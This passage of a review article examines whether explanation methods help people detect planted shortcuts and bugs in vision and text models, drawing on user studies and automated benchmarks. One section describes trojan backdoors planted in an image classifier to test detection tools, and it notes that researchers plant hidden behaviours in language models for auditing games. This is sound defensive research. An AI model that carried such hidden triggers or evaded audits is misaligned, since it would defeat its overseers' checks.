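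One possible remedy is to let a program propose the concepts. The method ACE cuts images into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept, so the user does not have to think of the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this kind of segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions had a different weakness. When a model relied on the tag and was given a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training images also had tags, which a user might well notice. But for an X-ray without a tag, the faulty and normal models' rankings were too similar for the team's test to tell apart.

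A common way of scoring such rankings, the identical class metric, made the problem worse. It is the fraction of the top training images that belong to the same class as the test image. If the ten most influential images for a tagged pre-puberty X-ray are all tagged pre-puberty X-rays, the metric is 1.0, the maximum. The model then seems to have learned what hands look like before puberty, even though it has learned to find the tag. The metric improved when models relied on a planted signal, and the team warns that it could give users "illusory confidence" in such models.

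### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

The 2022 user study had what the earlier one lacked, a control group that saw predictions without explanations. It had 200 participants, who judged models that name dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of two groups and warned only one group that the models might rely on spurious signals. Participants again rated how likely they were to recommend each model, this time for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median ratings were:

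| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model, and the team concludes that none of the methods was effective. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median rating below the middle of the scale. This fits how TCAV works, since it scores a named signal separately, while heat map users have to judge by eye whether a bright patch is a problem.

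Among people who had received no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Influence functions also lowered the normal model's rating by one point, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the normal model one point above the spurious one, while the control group rated them equally.

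That gap may be evidence that the explanations helped, but it is weak. People in the control group who had received the warning rated the spurious model one point above the normal one, although they had no explanation to mislead them. If a one-point gap can appear in the wrong direction for no obvious reason, another of the same size should not count for much. The study gives good reason to doubt that these explanations alone would have stopped people from deploying a faulty model, but it is much weaker evidence that they contributed nothing.

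### From ratings to real debugging

Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, the people who would do this work. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. Adebayo (2022) writes in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, that practitioners struggle to use these tools in practice. The study is weaker evidence for that claim than one with 200 engineers would be. Experienced engineers might get more from a heat map than novices do, though they might also trust it too much.

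The rating is also an indirect measure of whether somebody found the bug, because it combines what a person noticed with how much risk they would accept. One participant might see that a model relies on backgrounds and still give it a 4, because its predictions are right and customers will photograph their dogs in similar places. Another might give it a 2 because the map looks blotchy, without suspecting the background. Asking "What is this model relying on?" would have separated the two. Both studies did collect reasons for the ratings, which is how the 2020 team knew that people were using the predictions.

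The participants also had only the material on the screen and could not run the checks an engineer normally can. Those checks could make an explanation more valuable, because an engineer could use them to follow up a vague suspicion. They could also make the explanation unnecessary, if she would have found the tag by browsing the training images. Neither study can show which is true.

The 2020 user study favoured the maps by showing people pictures that contained the planted background, so they did not have to find a revealing example themselves. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises this practice because it assumes that users always pick the right images to inspect. Suppose a tag appears in 2% of a hospital's X-rays. An engineer who inspects the maps of 20 random X-rays has only a 33% chance of seeing even one tag (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 100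 maps, her chance rises to 87%, but she still has to recognise the tag as the problem. The 2022 results suggest that maps of sound models would highlight it too.

The rest of Adebayo's thesis turns to tools that depend less on how a person interprets an explanation. In model guiding, one of these tools, an expert labels a small set of images and marks the features that matter in each. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its predictions match the expert's labels and it relies on the features the expert marked. Adebayo reports that this can correct wrong labels and remove a model's reliance on spurious signals. The expert has to know what a correct diagnosis depends on, which is more reasonable to expect of a radiologist than guessing which irrelevant cue a network has picked up.

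## Tests with planted shortcuts scored by computer

Between 2021 and 2023, several teams tested explanation methods without showing the explanations to anyone. They planted a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, in the training data, confirmed that the trained model used it, and had a computer score how well each method pointed to the shortcut. Researchers can repeat such a test on hundreds of models, but it measures only what an explanation contains, not whether anyone would notice it.

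### Making sure the model uses the shortcut

A low score is not evidence against an explanation method if the model ignored the shortcut. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to the 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, which placed birds against skies and dogs in bamboo forests. Zhou's team trained a model on the same data and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a correct map of such a model need not put all its weight on the background.

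Zhou and colleagues made other cues unreliable, so that a model could reach high accuracy only by using the planted shortcut. They took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly reassigned the labels, keeping each original label with probability r and otherwise switching it to the other species. They then altered only the photographs with one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignores the watermark will be right, on average, at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, which is 50% when r = 0.5. In that case, a model that labels 95% of 200 new photographs correctly must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing that well is practically zero.

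### Saliency maps on birds and chest X-rays

With r = 0.5, the team trained 100 models on five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70 models that scored above 95%, the team measured what share of each map's total weight fell on the altered part of the image. That share should have been close to 100%, however large the altered part was.

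None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to a perfect score. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of the other parts. On average, it put 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the image. Spreading the weight evenly would have put 40% there, so SHAP scored about halfway between chance and perfect.

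SHAP also gave more weight to watermarks when the team made them larger, although the models relied on small ones just as much. This makes it less useful for debugging, because engineers need the most help with cues that are hard to see. The methods were often worse at showing that a model relied on the absence of a watermark. When only one class has watermarks, a photograph without one is good evidence for the other class, but a map has nothing in the picture to highlight.

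Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it for any real debugging. The engineer trains a model that is certain to use a known cue, then checks whether the method reveals it.

A test on medical images gave a more favourable result. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained models to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. In 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images that showed the disease, they added one of three artefacts: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that hid the bottom of the picture. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so accuracy did not reveal when a model relied on it. The models' AUC rose as the artefact became more common, and almost reached 1 when every image showing the disease contained it.

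The team scored each explanation by the fraction of the artefact's pixels that ranked in the image's top 10% by attribution. It used only images in which adding or removing the artefact reversed the diagnosis, so the artefact must have mattered. A second score measured how much the explanation changed when the artefact was added.

SHAP did extremely well on the hospital tag but much worse on the vertical lines. It scores whole segments of an image, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one. The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which both use gradients, did poorly. This helps to reconcile the result with the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which tested four attribution methods that all relied on gradients.

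Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for detecting when a model relies on a spurious cue. Their main score supports a narrower claim, because it does not penalise a map for also marking other things. If a tag covers 1% of an X-ray, a map can earn a perfect score by including the whole tag in its top 10% of pixels, even though nine-tenths of those pixels lie outside the tag. SHAP's example maps tended to mark only the artefact, but the team left tests with people to future work.

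### Shortcuts made of words

Text allows a cleaner test, because a shortcut can be a word that appears nowhere else in the data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples with invented words that determined the label. In the simplest version, one word meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, those words counted only if a third word was also present. In another, the order of two words decided the label. These combinations imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 alone means little.

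To confirm that the models used the shortcuts, the team tested them on texts that each contained a shortcut. The models were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. The team then had each attribution method rank the words in every text and measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. For a two-word shortcut, precision is 0.5 if only one of the top two words is part of it.

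The team tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The table gives the range of precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the output.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
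| Gradient, average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The top two rows use the same gradients. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a list, which the researcher must reduce to one score. The researcher can compute the list's length, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), or average its numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel. For example, a word with gradients of 3 and −3 has a length of 4.2 and an average of 0. For BERT, using the length gave excellent results and averaging gave poor ones. Bastings and colleagues think averaging also explains why another team had found single-word shortcuts with a precision of only 12% to 13%.

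A published failure may therefore come from a setting rather than the method. Good results on one model may also not carry over to another, since the best method for BERT found only about half the shortcut words in most of the LSTM tests. Bastings and colleagues ran each test on a single trained model, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Sarpong and Commey report that, across the field, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached different conclusions about which method reflects the model most accurately.

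The invented words made the task easier than real debugging in one respect, because an engineer who sees a meaningless word at the top of a ranking will know that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tried a less conspicuous shortcut in beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. Researchers often read these weights as a measure of importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs, so a developer looking at the weights would almost certainly have missed the shortcut.

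### Removing a shortcut by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE features could help a person repair a model. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession.

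The team identified the SAE features that most affected the classifier's output. A person then looked at example texts for each feature and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as features for gendered words. This technique, SHIFT, raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as training on balanced data from the start. Switching off random features made almost no difference.

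SHIFT is useful because it needs no biographies of male nurses or female professors, which a developer might not have. Its result is good evidence that SAE features can help people fix a model, but weaker evidence that they help people discover a bug. Gender is one of the first cues anyone would suspect in such data, and an engineer could have found the problem by reading a few dozen training biographies.

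### Signals that people cannot see

Even an explanation that looks useless may contain information about a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues measured this in 2022 by replacing the human user with a second network. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the second network to recognize which came from models with the shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the second network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

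One reason for introducing EDS was that the measures Adebayo and colleagues used have different units for different methods. A similarity between two heat maps cannot be compared with a distance between two sets of concept scores. EDS puts all methods on one scale, where random explanations score about 0.5.

The models classified simple computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or faint noise over the whole image. The scores were:

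| Type of explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All three types contained some information about the shortcut. A computer could identify almost every faulty model from the 3dshapes heat maps, even when the images neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could use to recognize a faulty model.

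The second network was probably not detecting a highlighted shortcut. The team built artificial heat maps that were ideal in the usual sense, marking the shortcut whenever the model relied on it. On images of other classes without the shortcut, these maps scored 0.49 because they had nothing to mark. Real maps of such images in 3dshapes scored at least 0.98, so training with a shortcut must have changed the maps in some other way.

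An engineer could not easily use this signal. The researchers trained the second network on 140 models they had already sorted into faulty and sound, then tested it on the same shortcut. Anyone who could prepare that training set would already know what to look for. The result would be more useful if a network trained on many planted shortcuts could also recognise a new one.

### Trojans and the edge detector

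In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues built a benchmark from trojans, which are planted faults that make a model give a wrong answer the researchers chose when it sees a specific trigger. An attribution map can mark a trigger only if the user has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues think this is one reason explanation methods have found comparatively few unknown bugs. Researchers also plant similar hidden behaviours in language models for auditing games.

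The team put 12 trojans into a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four used a visual style, such as a jaguar's coat, applied to the whole picture. The other four used ordinary objects, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network label the image "cicada". The patches worked in 92% to 98% of test images and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the objects worked in only 31% to 43%.

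For the attribution methods, the team made the task easier by supplying images that already contained a patch. It measured how closely each map matched the patch's outline and did the same for an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. Most of the 16 attribution methods struggled to beat the edge detector.

Feature synthesis tools construct or search for image features that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the results will resemble the trigger. They don't need an image that contains the trigger. In this part of the study, 1,000 people looked at the output of nine such tools and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People succeeded no more than half the time with any tool, and none of the tools worked for the style trojans. The team warns that models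 learn trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find.

The benchmark led to a public contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

### Do the maps show the model or the picture?

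If an edge detector can match an attribution method, the method's map may mark a shortcut simply because it stands out in the picture. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this idea in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained three sets of models. For the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training photographs had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. For the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave no information about the animal. The third set was trained on photographs without watermarks.

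The models in the first set used the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 when watermarks still appeared mostly on dogs, and fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The models trained on evenly distributed watermarks scored about 0.89 in both cases. An attribution method useful for debugging would have clearly separated the two sets.

The team divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. For all three sets of models, this ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on which of the five attribution methods was used. Whether the watermark had been a useful shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The models trained without watermarks had the highest ratios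 on watermarked images.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The retrained models performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present, instead of more. These two methods seem to respond strongly to the raw numbers that encode a picture.

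This likely explains the false alarms in the 2022 study, in which maps of normal models highlighted the hospital tag. It also weakens the evidence from earlier successes, because in a test with a bright tag and no control model, a method may highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. An engineer who sees a highlighted watermark therefore still needs a counterfactual experiment to check whether the model uses it.

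All five methods gave slightly more weight to the watermark when it had been a real shortcut, so the maps did contain a little information about the model. The team used one type of network and left the methods at their default settings, although Bastings and colleagues had shown that settings can matter a great deal. The team also didn't test the form of SHAP that covers whole segments, which had done best on the X-rays, so the study doesn't rule out every attribution method.

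### Tracing an error to part of a training image

A map of a test image cannot show a shortcut that is missing from that image, and influence functions do not mark where the shortcut is in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, October 2025) combined the two approaches by marking the part of each training image that affected the prediction.

Like influence functions, their method compares the gradients of the loss on a training image and on the test image. Its score is the cosine of the angle between them:

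S = cos( ∇L(train), ∇L(test) ).

A score near 1 means learning from the training image also helps with the test image, and a negative score means it hurts. The method then computes how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heat map on that image.

Bacha and George planted a shortcut in the training data of a model that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but left the test images unchanged, and the model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause. Their new method picked out training images of sheep with the red square and highlighted the square. In a larger test, they varied the share of dog training images with a patch from 0% to 100%. As the patch became more common, the model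 relied on it more and the method's maps gave it more weight.

This is promising for finding unknown bugs, because the engineer can start from an ordinary mistake without suspecting the red square. But the researchers did not include the control that Clark and colleagues used, a model trained on images in which the square is equally common on sheep and cows, so the maps might have marked the square partly because it is bright and has sharp edges. They also did not test whether people could find a shortcut faster with the method than by looking through the training images of sheep, where a red square in the corner would be easy to notice.

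## User studies of people debugging models

The best-known study of whether explanations help people notice a planted shortcut is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

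The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky, and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

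| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it the second time. The explanations probably caused much of this change, but the study can't show how much, because no group looked at the photographs twice without them. A second look gives people more time to spot a pattern, and being asked the same question again can make them think their first answer was incomplete. The two mistakes were also strong clues that the snow mattered, and 12 students had named it without explanations. If a control group had gone from 12 students to 20 on a second look without explanations, the gain from LIME would have been 5 students rather than 13.

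Two other experiments in the paper come closer to practical debugging. They used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, in which headers and authors' names reveal the correct label. A classifier trained on the raw posts was right 94.0% of the time on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about religion. A version trained on cleaned posts scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both were good at picking the version that worked better on websites, although the other version scored higher on held-out posts. In the second experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning read explanations of the worse classifier and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier more accurate on the websites.

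Neither experiment had a group that worked without explanations. The nearest comparison is an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which people looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem. That suggests the explanations helped, though a comparison between separate studies is weak evidence.

### Data scientists and over-trust

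In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested professional model builders on less obvious faults. The team asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into 1994 US census records. A model trained on these records predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one case, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at age 38.

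Eleven data scientists at a large technology company received the data, a trained model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP on a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column, f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …, so users can plot and inspect each one. After exploring freely, they all answered ten questions. Six of these directed them towards a problem, for example by asking how age related to income. The team gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

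| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

People can recognise the last two problems from general experience. The other four were faults planted in the data, and participants caught them in 11 of 44 chances (25%), even with lenient scoring and questions that indicated where to look.

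Some participants saw the evidence and explained it away. One noticed the spike at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, which agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test was bound to agree because it relied on the same faulty data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

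Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust. In these cases the explanation had shown the fault, but the person did not act on it. The study can't show whether the tools helped overall, because every participant used one. A plain chart of the high earners' ages would also have shown a suspicious number of 38-year-olds.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not detectably less willing to deploy it or more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

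Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant on charts explaining single predictions, and only 1.9% did on the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but the team had not planned this analysis in advance.

A survey of how useful an explanation seems is poor evidence that it helps with debugging, because confident people can miss most of the faults. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, surveyed 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming. The paper's method, FeatureSHAP, uses the idea behind SHAP to score whole parts of a prompt, such as the task description and each requirement. The professionals found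 the scores meaningful and said the scores helped them decide whether to rely on the output. The survey did not count how many errors they caught.

An example in the paper shows why the difference matters. A score near zero for a requirement may mean that the model ignored it, in which case the code may be wrong, or that the model met it without needing to be told. The developer would have to test the code to find out which, and might have tested it anyway.

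### Correct explanations that did not help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) helps test whether people fail only because explanations describe models badly. The explanation it studied was the model's own formula, so it could not be unfaithful. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price.

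The formula had a weakness that a careful reader could find, since it took no account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. The researchers measured how far people moved away from the model's inflated price:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
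| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices lowered to typical American levels | People corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The first two experiments also had a group with no model. That group made larger errors than the others on ordinary apartments but gave lower, more sensible prices for the odd ones. The team thinks the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple message about the unusual layout removed the disadvantage.

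Crowd workers correcting a price have a different task from engineers looking for a bug, and the paper contains a good counterexample to its main result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a black box. The formula thus helped experts who were looking for a weakness, even though it hindered lay people who were not looking for one.

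*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a similar test with saliency maps. The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who misunderstood the directions. Each participant did two tasks involving models that detect buses and trains. In the first, they compared a correctly trained model with one trained on mislabelled data, in which cars, vans and trucks replaced buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about new images and which they would deploy. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

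The researchers randomly assigned people to one of seven groups. One group saw no maps. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", either with the examples only or throughout the task. The team drew the artificial oracle maps by simple rules to be as helpful as possible. In the first task, if a model detected a bus or train, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle when there was one. If the model did not detect a bus or train, the map highlighted some other object. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always revealed the correct answer.

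| Maps | Correct when comparing models | Correct when predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. The drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad, a harmful effect, came closest to significance. But each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit, such as the 12-point gain from SmoothGrad on the examples.

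The oracle result is informative despite the small groups. Anyone who had worked out the rules could have answered every question about the two models correctly. People shown the oracle maps still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy was only about 85%. Their descriptions of how the models differed varied widely, even though the rules behind the maps were simple.

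The team's conclusion that explanations helped people describe the models holds only for the oracle maps in the first task, where 5 of 12 people mentioned that the faulty model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 1 of 6 without maps. In the blur task, blurring the image did not change the model's answer when the model had found no bus or train. The maps seem to have distracted people from this simple pattern, which 5 of the 6 people without maps pointed out, compared with only 4 of 12 with oracle maps and 3 of 24 with real ones.

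Part of the failure therefore lies in how people read explanations, and a more faithful method would not fix that part. Faithfulness still matters, though. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) corrected the errors that altered images cause in heat maps, and users did better at their tasks with the corrected maps. Better task performance is not the same as finding a bug, but it suggests that developers of explanation methods need to work on both faithfulness and how people read explanations.

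### Practitioners with a full set of tools

In most of these studies, participants had one kind of explanation and little freedom to investigate. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour with a much richer interface. It combined saliency maps, a table of the model's mistakes, expert information about birds, and statistics on how often the model used features such as "cactus" or "green". To produce the statistics, crowd workers had to label what the saliency maps highlighted.

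The model identified ten species of bird, and the team had planted several bugs through its choice of training images. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus. The pine grosbeaks were red males, so the model often mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches. Some bugs led to wrong predictions. Others were hidden because the prediction was correct, as when the model recognised the hooded merganser, a duck, by the water around it.

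Participants scored one point for identifying a bug and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for describing a bug well without proposing a correction. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. Balayn and colleagues regard the process as mostly successful. The proposed corrections were often specific. For example, some participants suggested putting male and female grosbeaks in separate classes.

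The scores probably overstate what people would have found alone, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with each participant after the free exploration. Their plots also exclude three experienced practitioners who had each found fewer than two bugs and did not want to search for bugs by examining the model's features.

This study also had no control group, and participants usually started with the table of mistakes, an ordinary testing tool. The closest comparison is with the team's earlier interviews, in which practitioners described how they would debug a similar model from example images and predictions. Most of them did not mention checking a suspected cause. Participants using the interface more often checked their ideas against further images or the feature statistics, so the explanations may have made them more thorough.

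The hidden bugs, in which a correct prediction rests on a bad cue, are the best test of what explanations add because the table of mistakes does not show them. Participants generally did not consider this possibility until a researcher prompted them. A few found such bugs without help. Some noticed irrelevant highlights on nearby, correctly classified images while investigating a mistake, and others saw surprising features such as "water" in the statistics.

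The explanations also led people to wrong conclusions. Some participants assumed whatever the map highlighted in a correct prediction must be a sensible feature. Others formed a theory from a few images and never checked it. One participant decided the model was biased towards colour for most species, looked for images that confirmed this, and did not search for other bugs.

### When people know what kind of bug to look for

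Enouen and Galhotra (2025) made the search much easier in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, then uses only those scores to choose a label. Six computer science graduate students reviewed the concepts in several such models and flagged the concepts that seemed irrelevant. Their instructions described a model that recognised wolves by the snow, so they knew what kind of fault to look for.

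The researchers used two standard datasets with known shortcuts. In one, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. In the other, the shortcut for telling cats from dogs is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Of the two models, PIP-Net represented concepts as patches from the training images, and Post-hoc CBM used words such as "beach" and "harbor". The researchers had added some potentially spurious words to the word list.

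They then tried two repairs. The first only removed the flagged concepts. The second, CBDebug, used the flags to give more weight to training images that went against the shortcut and to alter some that followed it, then retrained the model. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the type of image where the model does worst, such as water birds on land.

| Model and task | Original | Flagged concepts removed | After CBDebug |
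|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts helped PIP-Net slightly and made the other model much worse, so most of the improvement came from the retraining. The students' flags helped the retraining method, but the students did not always agree. Two students who judged the same PIP-Net model agreed on 97.9% of concepts for the birds and 82.4% for the cats and dogs. For the concepts expressed in words, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%.

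Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, flag the concepts in words. With its flags, CBDebug reached 58.3% on the birds and 87.5% on the cats and dogs, about as good as with the students' flags. Deciding that "beach" is not part of a bird takes common sense and little insight into the model. These sessions are good evidence that a readable list of concepts makes a known type of fault easy to mark for repair. They give little evidence about unknown bugs, and nobody tried to find the shortcut without the list, for instance by looking at the backgrounds in the training images.

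### Why the results differ

The studies differed in how visible the fault was, how much help people had, and what the researchers compared:

| Task | Could people see signs of the fault without an explanation? | Did they know what to look for? | Participants | Group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | Yes, in two of ten predictions | Researchers asked which cue the model used | 27 graduate students | None |
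| Census records | Yes, by examining the data | Questions directed them to the right columns | 11 data scientists | None |
| Apartment prices | Yes, in the apartment's layout | Only those who saw the warning | 3,800 crowd workers | Saw predictions only |
| Buses and trains | Yes, in the example predictions | No | 42 people with some machine learning experience | Saw images and predictions only |
| Bird species | For some of the bugs | Researchers later raised four failures | 18 practitioners | None |
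| Lists of concepts | Yes, in the training images | Yes | 6 graduate students | None |

The favourable results in the table come from studies without a control group, while the two studies with one found no clear benefit and some harm. The 2022 user study by Adebayo and colleagues, which also had a control group, was discouraging too. Im and colleagues mention an exception, a 2022 study by Valerie Chen and others in which LIME significantly improved people's performance on tasks that included model debugging. They note that one of the other tasks was an artificial problem with only two variables.

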